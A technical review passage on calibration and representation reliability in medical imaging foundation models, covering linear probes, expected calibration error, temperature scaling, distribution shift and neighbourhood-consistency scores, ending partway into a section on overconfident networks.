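# Calibration and Reliability of Foundation-Model Representations in Medicine and Other High-Stakes Uses

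## What a pretrained representation is and how reliability is measured

A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained on broad data, usually without labels for any one task, and then adapted to many tasks. In medicine the data are mostly images (X-rays, CT scans, photographs of the retina, slides of tissue), along with patient records and signals such as the electrocardiogram. Jiao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models Meet Medical Image Interpretation*, date the term's systematic introduction to Stanford University in 2021. They say foundation models appeal to medicine because experts have labelled few medical images, while hospitals hold many unlabelled ones that the models can learn from.

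Such a model often outputs a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, rather than a diagnosis. Another developer then trains a small model on those numbers to estimate the probability of, for example, pneumonia or a particular tumour grade. A doctor who reads "80%" needs to know whether about 80 in 100 patients given that probability have the disease, and whether that still holds in a hospital that supplied none of the training data.

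### From image to probability

An encoder is the part of a model that maps an input to its representation. RAD-DINO, which Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft presented in *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision*, is an encoder for chest X-rays. It takes an X-ray at 518 by 518 pixels and divides it into 1,369 squares of 14 by 14 pixels. Each layer of the network then updates the description of each square using the descriptions of all the others. An extra slot, called the classification token, accumulates a summary of the whole image. After the last layer, this slot holds the representation, which consists of 768 numbers, none of which has a meaning on its own that a radiologist could name.

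A head turns the numbers into a prediction. The simplest head is linear: it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. With $e$ for the representation, $w$ for the weights and $b$ for the constant, the result is a score called a logit, which the logistic function squeezes into a probability:

$$z = w \cdot e + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-z)}$$

A logit of 1.39 gives a probability of 0.80. This head has 769 parameters to learn, compared with 87 million in the encoder. For a choice among $K$ diagnoses, the head computes one logit $z_k$ per diagnosis, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, $p_k = \exp(z_k)/\sum_j \exp(z_j)$. The model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its predicted answer. If it assigns a patient a 20% probability of pneumonia, it predicts "no pneumonia" with a confidence of 80%.

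RAD-DINO learned from 838,000 images without disease labels. Its training method, DINOv2, uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. The student receives an image with some squares blanked out and has to predict the features that the teacher computes for the missing squares. It also receives small crops and has to match the teacher's features for the wider view. To fill the gaps well, the network has to encode anatomy and texture. Other medical encoders do use labels. According to Google's documentation, its CXR Foundation model learned from 821,544 chest X-rays labeled "normal" or "abnormal" and from the radiologists' reports.

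RAD-DINO's 768 numbers include information that radiology reports rarely mention. Pérez-García and colleagues trained a linear classifier on them that identified the patient's sex with 99.6% accuracy. A representation can also lose information that is in the image. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (Muthyala, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested five encoders, with representations of 512 to 4,096 numbers, by making tiny changes to X-rays and checking whether a linear classifier could tell changed images from clean ones. The results are given as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. For small blurred patches, the summary representation scored 0.500 to 0.503. Wherever the summary scored at or near chance, features from only the affected squares, taken from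 the same run of the same encoder, scored 0.99 or more. The summarising step had therefore lost detail that was still present in the squares. On real lesions, AUC from the summary was up to 0.243 lower for the smaller lesions of a class than for the larger ones. A benchmark on enlarged hearts would not reveal this loss, because an enlarged heart fills much of the image.

### Probing and fine-tuning

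An encoder is frozen if the developer leaves its weights unchanged, and a linear head trained on top of it is a linear probe. Fine-tuning also trains some or all of the encoder's weights on the new task. This requires more computing, more labels, and access to the weights.

Whether frozen representations or full fine-tuning predicts better depends on the task. *A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection* (2025) found that frozen representations from TANGERINE, a lung CT model, were competitive with rival models, but full fine-tuning did better, especially on cancer. By contrast, Kiraly, Baur and colleagues (2024) report in *Health AI Developer Foundations* that small non-linear heads on frozen CXR Foundation representations beat a model fine-tuned on the entire dataset for tuberculosis and for severe outcomes of COVID-19. Encoder rankings can also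 change with the method. In *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology*, which tested 34 encoders on 39 tasks, the encoder that ranked first under fine-tuning ranked twelfth under linear probing.

*Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (Huang and Razavian, 2026) uses linear probes to study confidence, partly because a small head has less room to overfit, and overfitting is a known cause of overconfidence. But a probe's probabilities depend on the encoder, the head, the task and the patients together. A representation by itself contains no probabilities, so it cannot be calibrated. The closest concept is representation reliability, which measures how well heads built on an input's representation predict for that input, averaged over tasks.

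### Why a hospital may receive only the numbers

Many hospitals and research groups never get the encoder itself. *Taking medical imaging embeddings 3D* (Kiraly and Traverse, 2024) announced a Google model for CT scans, available for research only, as an online service that returns 1,408 numbers for each scan a researcher uploads. Developers withhold encoders partly because some datasets come with terms that forbid releasing models trained on them, as Kiraly, Baur and colleagues explain. A service that returns only representations complies with those terms.

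Privacy is also a concern. In *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) describe generative models that reproduce near-copies of training images. They also describe membership inference, which is working out whether a person's data were in the training set. If everyone in that set had been seen for the same condition, membership alone reveals the diagnosis. According to Huang and Razavian, privacy is why developers of several recent medical models release features but withhold weights.

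The practice is far from universal. Google publishes weights for its X-ray, tissue and skin models, in part because many institutions cannot send patient images to an outside cloud. Hospitals also send representations to developers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes this arrangement, in which the holder of the images computes the representations and shares them instead of the images. This gives patients limited protection. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) considers a hypothetical attacker who has the shared representations, the public encoder and some other scans. On one dataset, the attacker's first guess linked a representation to the right patient up to 99% of the time.

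A user who has only the representation, without the model that produced it, can train a head and correct its probabilities but cannot fine-tune the model. If the service returns a single summary of an image, the user cannot recover a small nodule that is missing from the summary.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition for a predicted answer $\hat{Y}$, its confidence $\hat{P}$ and the true answer $Y$ as

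$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Of all predictions made at 80% confidence, 80% should be right, and likewise at every other level. With finite data nobody can check this exactly, because hardly any two cases share precisely the same confidence. The usual remedy is to sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is

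$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of cases in bin $m$, acc the share of them that the model got right, and conf their mean confidence.

Suppose a head makes 100 predictions, grouped by confidence into two bins. The first bin has 60 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.95, and 54 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.90. The second has 40 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.70, and 30 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.75. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05.

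The formula uses the absolute value of each gap, so the result doesn't show that the model is overconfident in the upper bin and underconfident in the lower one. These gaps nearly cancel when averaged over all 100 cases, and the model looks almost perfectly calibrated, with a confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.84. Gaps can also cancel within a bin, which the formula doesn't capture, so the result depends on where the bins begin and end.

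Chance also affects ECE. With samples of 60 and 40, a model perfectly calibrated at these two confidence levels would still have an ECE of about 0.04 on average, because the number of correct answers varies from sample to sample. The 0.05 in the example is therefore hardly evidence of miscalibration. Medical test sets are often small, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two models' ECEs is hard to trust without a margin of error.

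The Brier score needs no bins. For a yes-or-no outcome $y_i$, coded 1 or 0, and a predicted probability $p_i$, it is the mean squared difference:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The version for several classes also sums over the classes, which doubles the score when there are two, so published scores are comparable only if they use the same version. Lower scores are better. If the outcome in the example is whether the answer was right, and each case is assigned its bin's mean confidence, the score is 0.1315. Miscalibration contributes 0.0025 of that, the square of the 0.05 gap. The rest arises because right and wrong answers in the same bin share the same confidence. The Brier score therefore measures more than calibration, and a developer cannot tell from a poor score what to repair.

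### Temperature scaling

Post-hoc recalibration adjusts a trained model's probabilities with labelled data that the developer has held back. The best-known method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and one below 1 makes the prediction more confident. With two classes, $T = 2$ takes the square root of the odds, so the 80% pneumonia prediction (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 67% (odds of 2 to 1). The developer picks the $T$ that maximizes the likelihood of the held-out labels. Dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order, so the predicted answers and the accuracy stay the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox published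 in 1958, and proves that no other linear adjustment of the logits leaves every predicted answer unchanged.

Guo and colleagues popularized temperature scaling. On a standard set of everyday photographs, it cut the ECE of one large network from 16.53% to 1.26%. But a single parameter cannot correct the worked example above, because the upper bin needs less confidence and the lower bin more, while any change in $T$ moves both in the same direction. With a small calibration set, the model may also get every held-out case right. Mattei and Loureiro show that the best-fitting temperature then goes to zero, which pushes the model's confidence to 100% on every prediction.

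### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

A more accurate model can be less well calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, measured a network called ConvNeXt at 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer reached only 81.8% accuracy but had an ECE of 0.038. ConvNeXt was underconfident, meaning it was right more often than its confidence scores implied.

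Ranking patients by risk is another separate ability, which AUC measures. Halving every patient's predicted risk leaves their order and the AUC unchanged, but a previously calibrated model would then underestimate risk by half. Conversely, a model that gives every patient the population's average risk is calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. Ranking is enough for choosing which 50 scans a radiologist should read first, but a rule such as "biopsy above 10%" depends on the predicted risk itself.

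A model can be calibrated and rank patients well overall but still misstate the risk in particular groups. Suppose a model gives every patient at two hospitals of equal size a 20% risk of having a disease, when the actual rate is 10% at one hospital and 30% at the other. The rate across both hospitals is 20%, so the model is calibrated on the pooled patients and its ECE is zero, yet it is wrong by ten percentage points at each hospital. If doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is above 25%, they will treat nobody at the second hospital, even though 30% of its patients have the disease.

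*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes the general form of this problem. The expected Brier score is the sum of calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss. Grouping loss is the variation in true risk among patients who receive the same score. In the two-hospital case, the Brier score is 0.16. Calibration loss is zero, and grouping loss is 0.01, the square of the ten-point error. The other 0.15 would remain even if the model knew each hospital's rate, assuming that nothing else distinguishes the patients. Temperature scaling cannot reduce grouping loss because it treats identical scores identically. The hospitals have to be examined separately, which requires labels from each.

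### Two sources of uncertainty

The split between the 0.15 and the 0.01 corresponds to the old distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* defines aleatoric, or irreducible, uncertainty as what would remain if the best possible model had unlimited data. A blurred film causes this kind of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as when a disease was rare in the training data, and more data or a better model can reduce it.

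In practice, the line between irreducible uncertainty and lack of knowledge is less clear. The biosignals review counts imperfect annotation as irreducible, while *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation* lists disagreement between annotators under lack of knowledge. What counts as irreducible also depends on the information the model receives. A 5 mm nodule may be clear in the X-ray but absent from the 768 numbers that represent the image. A developer who has only those numbers cannot remove the resulting uncertainty by adding labels, but one who has the image can reduce it. The predicted probability does not distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty. A 20% risk may reflect a well-studied group in which one patient in five falls ill, or a patient unlike any in the training data.

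### When the data change

Guo and colleagues assumed that the data for training, recalibration and testing all come from the same distribution. Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers that contains the correct answer at a chosen rate, relies on a similar assumption. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it receives in use.

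The inputs can change while the link between image and disease stays the same. For example, a new scanner changes the contrast and noise in an image without any change in the patient's lungs. Google warns that CXR Foundation, which was trained only on images from the United States and India, may not generalise well to other countries or to manufacturers absent from the training data.

Label frequencies can change between training and use. *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm*, a review of models that predict the heart-rhythm disorder atrial fibrillation, reports that some models trained on high-risk groups may overstate the risk in low-risk ones. In one of the studies it covers, resetting the model to the low-risk group's base rate improved calibration substantially. If only the frequency has changed, multiplying each patient's odds by the ratio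 of the new population odds of disease to the old ones corrects the predictions exactly. When a disease falls from 20% to 5% of patients, a prediction of 50% should drop to 17%.

A change in the relation between input and label is harder to correct, since the same image now has a different correct label. The chest X-rays in the American NIH collection have labels that software extracted from radiology reports. Three radiologists later marked the abnormalities afresh in 3,543 of those images. Muthyala and colleagues used the new marks to study lesion size, but the two sets of labels also illustrate how the relation can shift. If a head is trained on the report-based labels and then tested against the radiologists' marks, the images are similar but the rule for labeling them is different.

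Finally, the mix of subgroups can change. In the two-hospital example, the 20% figure is right only while the hospitals contribute equal numbers of patients. If the second comes to supply 80% of them, the true pooled rate is 26%. A less obvious example is a change in the mix of treated and untreated patients. Muthyala and colleagues cite a benchmark of eight foundation models in which classifiers for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, relied on the presence of a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube as treatment, so a test set full of treated patients overstates such a classifier's accuracy. The classifier will do worse in an emergency department, where the patients with a collapsed lung do not have a tube yet.

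## Scoring a representation before any task is known

Calibration error, the Brier score and temperature scaling all need labels from the task, but the developer of an encoder often doesn't know what tasks others will use it for. Ardeshir and Azizan (2022), in *Embedding Reliability*, therefore asked whether a few characteristics of an image's representation could predict how well later models would do on that image. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Representation Reliability in Self-Supervised Learning Models*, formally defined reliability and proposed estimating it by training several encoders and checking whether they place the image among the same neighbours. A longer version, *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models* by Park, Julistiono and colleagues, extends the method to a single encoder. According to MIT's *How to assess a general-purpose AI model's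 reliability before it's deployed* (2024), the method could be especially useful in health care, where privacy can make a task's data unavailable.

### What makes a representation reliable

The definition starts from a set of encoders, a set of tasks $T$, and the best possible head for each combination of encoder and task. The reliability of the representation of an image $x$ is the average performance of those heads on that one image:

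$$\text{Reli}(x) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \text{Perf}_t\bigl(Y_t(x),\, y_t\bigr)$$

Here $Y_t(x)$ is the collection of predictions the heads make for task $t$, and $y_t$ is the correct answer. Assuming the best possible heads keeps badly trained ones from lowering the score.

One choice for Perf is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better. Suppose a patient has fluid around the lungs but neither pneumonia nor an enlarged heart, and the heads give these three conditions probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.16, which average 0.06, so the reliability is −0.06. If every head gave a probability of 0.5, it would be −0.25. Leaving the enlarged heart out of the task set would raise the reliability from −0.06 to −0.01, so an image's reliability is always relative to a set of tasks.

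Park and colleagues also allow two measures of performance that ignore the correct answer. Negative entropy is higher when predictions are far from an even split between the classes, and negative variance is higher for encoders whose heads agree with each other. If ten heads all give a 1% probability to a tumour that is present, the image looks very reliable on both measures and very unreliable on the Brier score. The theorems below are about variance.

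### Why the vectors cannot be compared directly

A standard way to estimate an ordinary classifier's uncertainty is to train several networks from different random starting points and see how far their predictions for a case differ. It would be convenient to do the same with representations and treat an image as unreliable when the networks produce different vectors for it.

Park and colleagues prove that this fails. However large a variance one asks for, there are encoders whose vectors for an image vary by at least that much while the best heads agree exactly, on every task. (If the vectors all have length 1, their variance cannot exceed 1, and the proof comes as close to that limit as one likes.)

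The coordinates of a representation have no meaning until someone trains a head on them. Suppose encoder A represents an X-ray as (1, 0), and encoder B is a copy of A that rotates every vector by 90 degrees, so it represents the same X-ray as (0, 1). A head on A with weights (2, 0) computes a score of 2. Rotating the weights as well, to (0, 2), gives a head on B that computes the same score for this X-ray and for every other image. Rotating any head on B back likewise gives an equivalent head on A, so the best heads on the two encoders perform equally well.

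Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, studied 18 public encoders, most of them medical. They took classifiers trained on one encoder's representations of chest X-rays and applied them unchanged to those of another encoder with vectors of the same length. The average AUC was 0.506, about the same as guessing. They then used 4,096 unlabelled X-rays to fit a linear map from the new encoder's vectors to the old one's. With this map, the classifiers kept an average of 98.7% of their original AUC.

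### Neighbours as anchors

Encoders can be compared by which images they place near each other, even though their coordinates are not comparable. If an X-ray lies close to the same reference image under every encoder, that reference image can serve as an anchor.

The anchor theorem makes this precise. Suppose a reference image lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of the patient's image under every encoder. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the heads' predictions for the reference image. Let $L$ cap how fast a head's output can change, so that moving a representation by a distance $d$ changes the prediction by at most $L \cdot d$. Then, for any task,

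$$\text{variance of the predictions for the patient} \le (\sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon + \sigma)^2$$

The proof compares two heads' predictions for a patient through their predictions for the reference image. Each head's predictions for the patient and the reference image differ by at most $L\varepsilon$, and the two heads' predictions for the reference image differ by an amount that $\sigma$ summarises. Adding the three gaps, one for each head and one between the heads, limits how far the heads can disagree about the patient. Averaging the squares over all pairs of encoders gives the bound.

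With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, the bound on the variance is about 0.037, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.19. Half the heads could still predict 31% and the other half 69%. The variance of a probability can never exceed 0.25, so with the same $L$ and $\sigma$ the bound is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ passes about 0.32. The bound also depends heavily on the head. Park and colleagues obtain $L = 1$ by constraining the weights, which an ordinary linear probe does not do. For a linear head with a logistic output, $L$ is a quarter of the norm of the weight vector. A norm of 20 gives $L = 5$, which makes the bound uninformative even for a neighbour at a distance of 0.1.

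The extended paper adds a converse result that an image with no consistent neighbour must be either out of distribution or unreliable. Here, an image is out of distribution if no reference image lies within $\varepsilon$ of it under any encoder, and unreliable if at least two heads disagree about it by more than a tolerance $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$.

This needs two further assumptions. All the heads must agree to within $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ on every reference image, which nobody can check before there is a task. The heads must also be bi-Lipschitz, so that their output changes at a rate of at least $m$ and at most $L$ as the representation moves. A neighbour is then "consistent" if it lies within $(L\varepsilon + 2\sigma_{\text{ref}})/m$ under every encoder. With the earlier numbers, $\sigma_{\text{ref}} = 0.05$ and $m = 0.5$, this distance is 0.4, four times the original $\varepsilon$.

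The second assumption is a serious restriction. A footnote in the paper gives linear heads as an example of bi-Lipschitz functions, but a linear head with fewer outputs than inputs cannot be bi-Lipschitz. If a head maps 768 numbers to one logit, the representation can move in 767 independent directions without changing the logit, so the rate of change has no positive lower bound. The converse therefore doesn't cover the usual diagnostic probe, and a lack of shared neighbours is a warning sign but not proof.

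### Counting shared neighbours

Before there is a task, nobody knows which reference images would make reliable anchors. Neighbourhood consistency, or NC, gets round this by counting many candidates, on the reasoning that an image with more consistent neighbours is more likely to have a reliable one among them. The procedure needs no labels:

1. Draw a set of reference images from the pretraining data.
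2. Run the reference images and the new image through each encoder.
3. For each encoder, list the $k$ reference images nearest to the new one.
4. For each pair of encoders, compute the Jaccard similarity of the two lists, which is the number of images on both lists divided by the number on at least one.
5. Combine the results over all pairs.

Suppose there are three encoders and $k = 4$. The first encoder's list is images 1, 2, 3 and 4, the second's is 2, 3, 4 and 7, and the third's is 3, 4, 8 and 9. The first two lists share three of their five distinct images, so their similarity is 0.6. The third list shares two of six distinct images with each of the others, for a similarity of 0.33 in both cases. The average similarity over the three pairs is 0.42.

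The published formula divides the sum by the square of the number of encoders instead of the number of pairs, so the score in this example is 0.14. Ten encoders in perfect agreement would score 0.45, not 1. Both versions rank the images the same way, but a reader who expects a scale from 0 to 1 will misjudge the scores.

A larger $k$ makes the list of neighbours more likely to include a reliable one, but that neighbour may be too far away to be much use as an anchor. Park and colleagues tried values from 1 to 1,000 with 5,000 reference images and got the best results at around 100.

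### One encoder instead of ten

Training several encoders takes a lot of computation, a limitation MIT acknowledged when it announced the method. The extended paper instead makes noisy copies of one encoder by adding a small random number, drawn from a normal distribution, to each weight, and then computes NC on the set of copies. Park and colleagues call this perturbation-based neighbourhood consistency, or PNC.

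Too little noise leaves the copies nearly identical and gives every image a high score, while too much makes the neighbours random and pushes every score towards zero. Park and colleagues try 21 noise levels between 0.00001 and 1 and keep the one at which scores vary most across the pretraining images, where some images have lost their neighbours and others have kept them.

This choice uses no labels, and it usually gives a correlation with reliability only slightly lower than the noise level that works best on the labelled test data. The correlation was 0.316 instead of 0.333 in one typical setting, and 0.038 instead of 0.090 in the worst.

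The anchor theorem also holds for noisy copies under a slightly weaker condition, that the reference image stays close on average over the copies rather than under every one. The theorem then limits how much predictions vary among the copies, but the user wants to know how good the original encoder's predictions are. The link between the two is an older observation that networks which tolerate small changes to their weights tend to do better on new data. This is a reasonable heuristic, but only experiments can show how far it holds here.

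NC needs only the outputs of several encoders, so a hospital could in principle compute it from several online services. A hospital that receives only outputs could not compute the other version, PNC, which requires the encoder's weights.

### Distance, length and a different question

Park and colleagues compared their scores with two simpler ones from out-of-distribution detection, which tries to recognise inputs unlike the training data. The distance score measures how far an image's representation lies from the nearest reference image, on the assumption that closer is more reliable. The norm score is the length of the representation vector, on the assumption that longer is more reliable. Both work with a single encoder, and the norm score doesn't need reference images.

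The distance score can miss a kind of unreliability that NC is designed to detect. Park and colleagues imagine a picture of a fox that one encoder places next to a dog and another places next to a cat. The distance score is good because the fox has a close neighbour under both encoders, but NC is low because the neighbours are different.

A more basic problem is that an out-of-distribution detector estimates whether an image comes from the pretraining distribution, while reliability concerns whether heads will get the image right. An X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner may look unlike anything in the pretraining data and still show a large pleural effusion that every head detects. Conversely, the representation of a typical X-ray can be unreliable because it has lost a small nodule.

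Distance in a representation is an unreliable sign that an input is out of distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that feature-based detectors measure how far away an input is in the representation, which is different from whether it is out of distribution. They argue that uncertainty-based detectors have a similar flaw, because an uncertain prediction doesn't necessarily mean the input is out of distribution. Larger models and more data did not remove the problem.

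### How well the scores predict reliability

Park and colleagues used two sizes of the image network ResNet (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) and three methods of training without labels (SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo). For each combination, they trained ten encoders that differed only in their random seed. They drew 5,000 reference images and set $k$ to 100.

To measure reliability, they trained linear heads to tell pairs of classes apart. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, gives 45 such tasks, and each image is used in the nine that involve its class. In some experiments, they pretrained the encoders on the dataset that supplied the tasks. In the others, they pretrained the encoders on TinyImageNet and took the tasks from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or STL-10. All of these datasets contain everyday photographs.

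The results are Kendall's τ values, which compare two rankings. τ is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.33 means that the image with the higher score is also the more reliable one in about two out of three pairs. The table shows six of the 30 settings, with reliability measured by the Brier score.

| Training method and network | Pretraining images → tasks | NC | Distance | Norm |
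|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| BYOL, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-100 | 0.17 | −0.16 | 0.15 |
| MoCo, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| SimCLR, ResNet-50 | TinyImageNet → CIFAR-100 | 0.12 | −0.06 | 0.02 |
| MoCo, ResNet-50 | TinyImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| BYOL, ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet → STL-10 | 0.02 | −0.22 | 0.08 |

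When pretraining and tasks used the same collection, NC had correlations of 0.17 to 0.37 and beat both simple scores in 11 of 12 settings. As expected from the rotation argument, the variance of the raw vectors performed poorly, with correlations between −0.19 and 0.11.

When the tasks came from a new collection, which is closer to how people use foundation models, the correlations for NC fell to between 0.01 and 0.16. At 0.16, the higher-scoring image is the more reliable one in 58% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The norm did better than NC in 7 of these 18 settings. NC still has the higher average correlation, about 0.12 against 0.09, but this is a small improvement given that NC requires training ten encoders, while the norm is just the length of one vector. Park and colleagues suggest that the norm does well here because it is good at detecting out-of-distribution images, which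 are more often unreliable when the tasks are new.

The best argument for NC is that its correlation is rarely negative. The distance score's correlation often was, and it depended on how distance was measured. In the first row of the table, switching from cosine to Euclidean distance moved the distance score's correlation from 0.25 to −0.05, and NC's from 0.33 to 0.27. NC's correlation was positive in the two-class tasks, but with BYOL encoders it was slightly negative (−0.003 and −0.023) when the heads had to choose among all ten classes of STL-10, although Park and colleagues say it is positive in all settings.

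PNC did about as well as NC, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.32 on the original collection and 0.04 to 0.18 on new ones. The PNC and NC figures are not strictly comparable, since PNC predicts the reliability of one encoder and NC predicts that of ten together. Still, a user with a single encoder seems to lose little by using PNC. Park and colleagues also tried directing the noise along the weight changes that affect the training loss most, which requires access to the loss function. With SimCLR encoders and two-class tasks, this helped whenever the tasks came from the pretraining collection. On new collections, it helped ResNet-50 but hurt ResNet-18.

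In all 30 settings, NC correlated more strongly with negative entropy than with the Brier score. This means it predicted the heads' confidence better than their correctness, although correctness matters more to a doctor.

These correlations are modest, even though the test setting was easy. The photographs are small, the networks are much smaller than RAD-DINO or its successors, and the "variety of tasks" consists of telling one kind of everyday object from another. Medical tasks on one X-ray can depend on very different features, from the outline of the heart to a spot a few millimetres wide. An NC score also isn't a probability, so finding out how often images with a score of 0.2 lead to wrong predictions still requires collecting labels and counting the errors.

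### When encoders agree and are wrong

The anchor theorem limits how much heads disagree but doesn't guarantee that they are correct. Ten encoders with the same blind spot can place an image among the same neighbours and support heads that all make the same mistake. This is a realistic worry when the encoders share a training recipe and differ only in random seed. If the summarising step discards small lesions in one encoder, it probably does so in the rest. An X-ray with a small nodule would then have the same healthy-looking neighbours under every encoder and get a high NC score, even though all ten diagnoses miss the nodule. Encoders can also be sensitive to the same medically irrelevant feature, such as the hospital a tissue sample came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) measures this dependence by looking at nearest neighbours.

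Work on medical encoders suggests that this happens in practice. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared 18 encoders on 2,500 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours two encoders had in common, then averaged this count over all pairs of encoders. The dataset an X-ray came from explained 48% of the variation in this agreement between images, while the medical findings explained 10%. The findings added less than one percentage point to what the dataset, the camera view and the patient's age and sex together explained.

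Agreement was highest, at 0.33, on a Vietnamese set of children's X-rays, and lowest, at 0.07, on a large set from a Boston hospital. The children's set probably scored highest because the sample contained few children's X-rays, so each had the others as its obvious neighbours. A high score on such an image would show that the encoders can recognise a child's chest, but not whether they can find pneumonia in it.

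The neighbours may not be clinically meaningful. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues asked a radiologist to judge, in 300 cases, which of two X-rays was clinically more similar to a third. No encoder matched the radiologist's choices significantly more often than chance. A second radiologist, who judged 100 of the same cases, agreed with the first on 73. NC relies on nearby images being informative about each other, so this result casts some doubt on its use on chest X-rays, although one radiologist's sense of similarity isn't the same as a shared diagnosis.

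Park and colleagues also propose using NC to choose between encoders, by picking the set with the highest scores. The study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues comes close to testing this idea. They trained small chest X-ray encoders by five methods, three times each with different random seeds, and found that ranking the methods by agreement gave a different order from ranking them by accuracy. Encoders trained to match images with their radiology reports shared 65% of their nearest neighbours, the most of any method, and were also the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.825. But encoders trained to recognise altered versions of the same image came second in agreement, at 61%, and were the least accurate, with an AUC of 0.734. Training on disease labels gave the second-highest AUC, 0.797, even though those encoders shared only 6% of their nearest neighbours, the fewest of any method.

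These results don't refute NC as a score for individual images, because Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared whole encoders and did not check whether the X-rays on which encoders disagree are the ones that heads get wrong. They do make NC look unpromising for a hospital that downloads several public encoders to avoid the cost of training ten. On chest X-rays, two public encoders shared on average fewer than one of an image's ten nearest neighbours, so nearly every patient would get a low score.

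### What has been tried on medical encoders

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of NC or PNC by name on medical encoders. *CANDOR* (2026) comes close by examining frozen medical encoders before anyone trains a head on them. It compares an image's nearest positive and negative examples among images acquired in the same way. This method requires labels, but the paper's comparisons include two label-free scores computed from an image's neighbours.

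*CRS-Bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) rated 15 encoders on skin, retinal and chest images by combining AUC, calibration, performance with few labels, and robustness to degraded images and a change of hospital. In 21 of the 105 pairs of encoders, the one with the better AUC had the worse combined rating. The ratings depend on labels and apply to an encoder as a whole, so they can't flag an individual patient whose representation is poor.

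Two pathology studies use disagreement among encoders to flag individual cases, but only after training on a known task. *When Foundation Models Disagree* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined several frozen encoders on seven tasks that involve classifying whole tissue slides. Its method checks whether the encoders reach the same decision about a slide and whether they find the evidence for it in the same places. The method improved calibration and the detection of wrong predictions compared with both the best single encoder and a simple average of the encoders. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues, 2026) trained models on several frozen encoders to learn from one another and used their consensus to measure uncertainty. This measure flagged likely failures, including on data from outside the training distribution.

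These results support the intuition behind NC that an image deserves less trust when encoders differ on it. The rotation problem does not arise because the results come from comparing predictions, which mean the same thing for every encoder, instead of vectors. However, someone must first choose the task and label the training slides.

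## Recalibrated confidence when the data change

A developer who knows the task and has enough labelled cases can use temperature scaling to match a model's confidence to its accuracy on similar data. When the model is used on different data, the correction can fall short or even leave the model worse calibrated than before. The result depends largely on whether the model was initially overconfident or underconfident, and on which cases the developer used to correct it.

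### From overconfident to underconfident networks

Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network of an older design with a newer 110-layer one on CIFAR-100. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. They attributed this gap to the training loss, which depends on the probability assigned to the correct answer. A large network that already classifies nearly every training image correctly can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities got worse.

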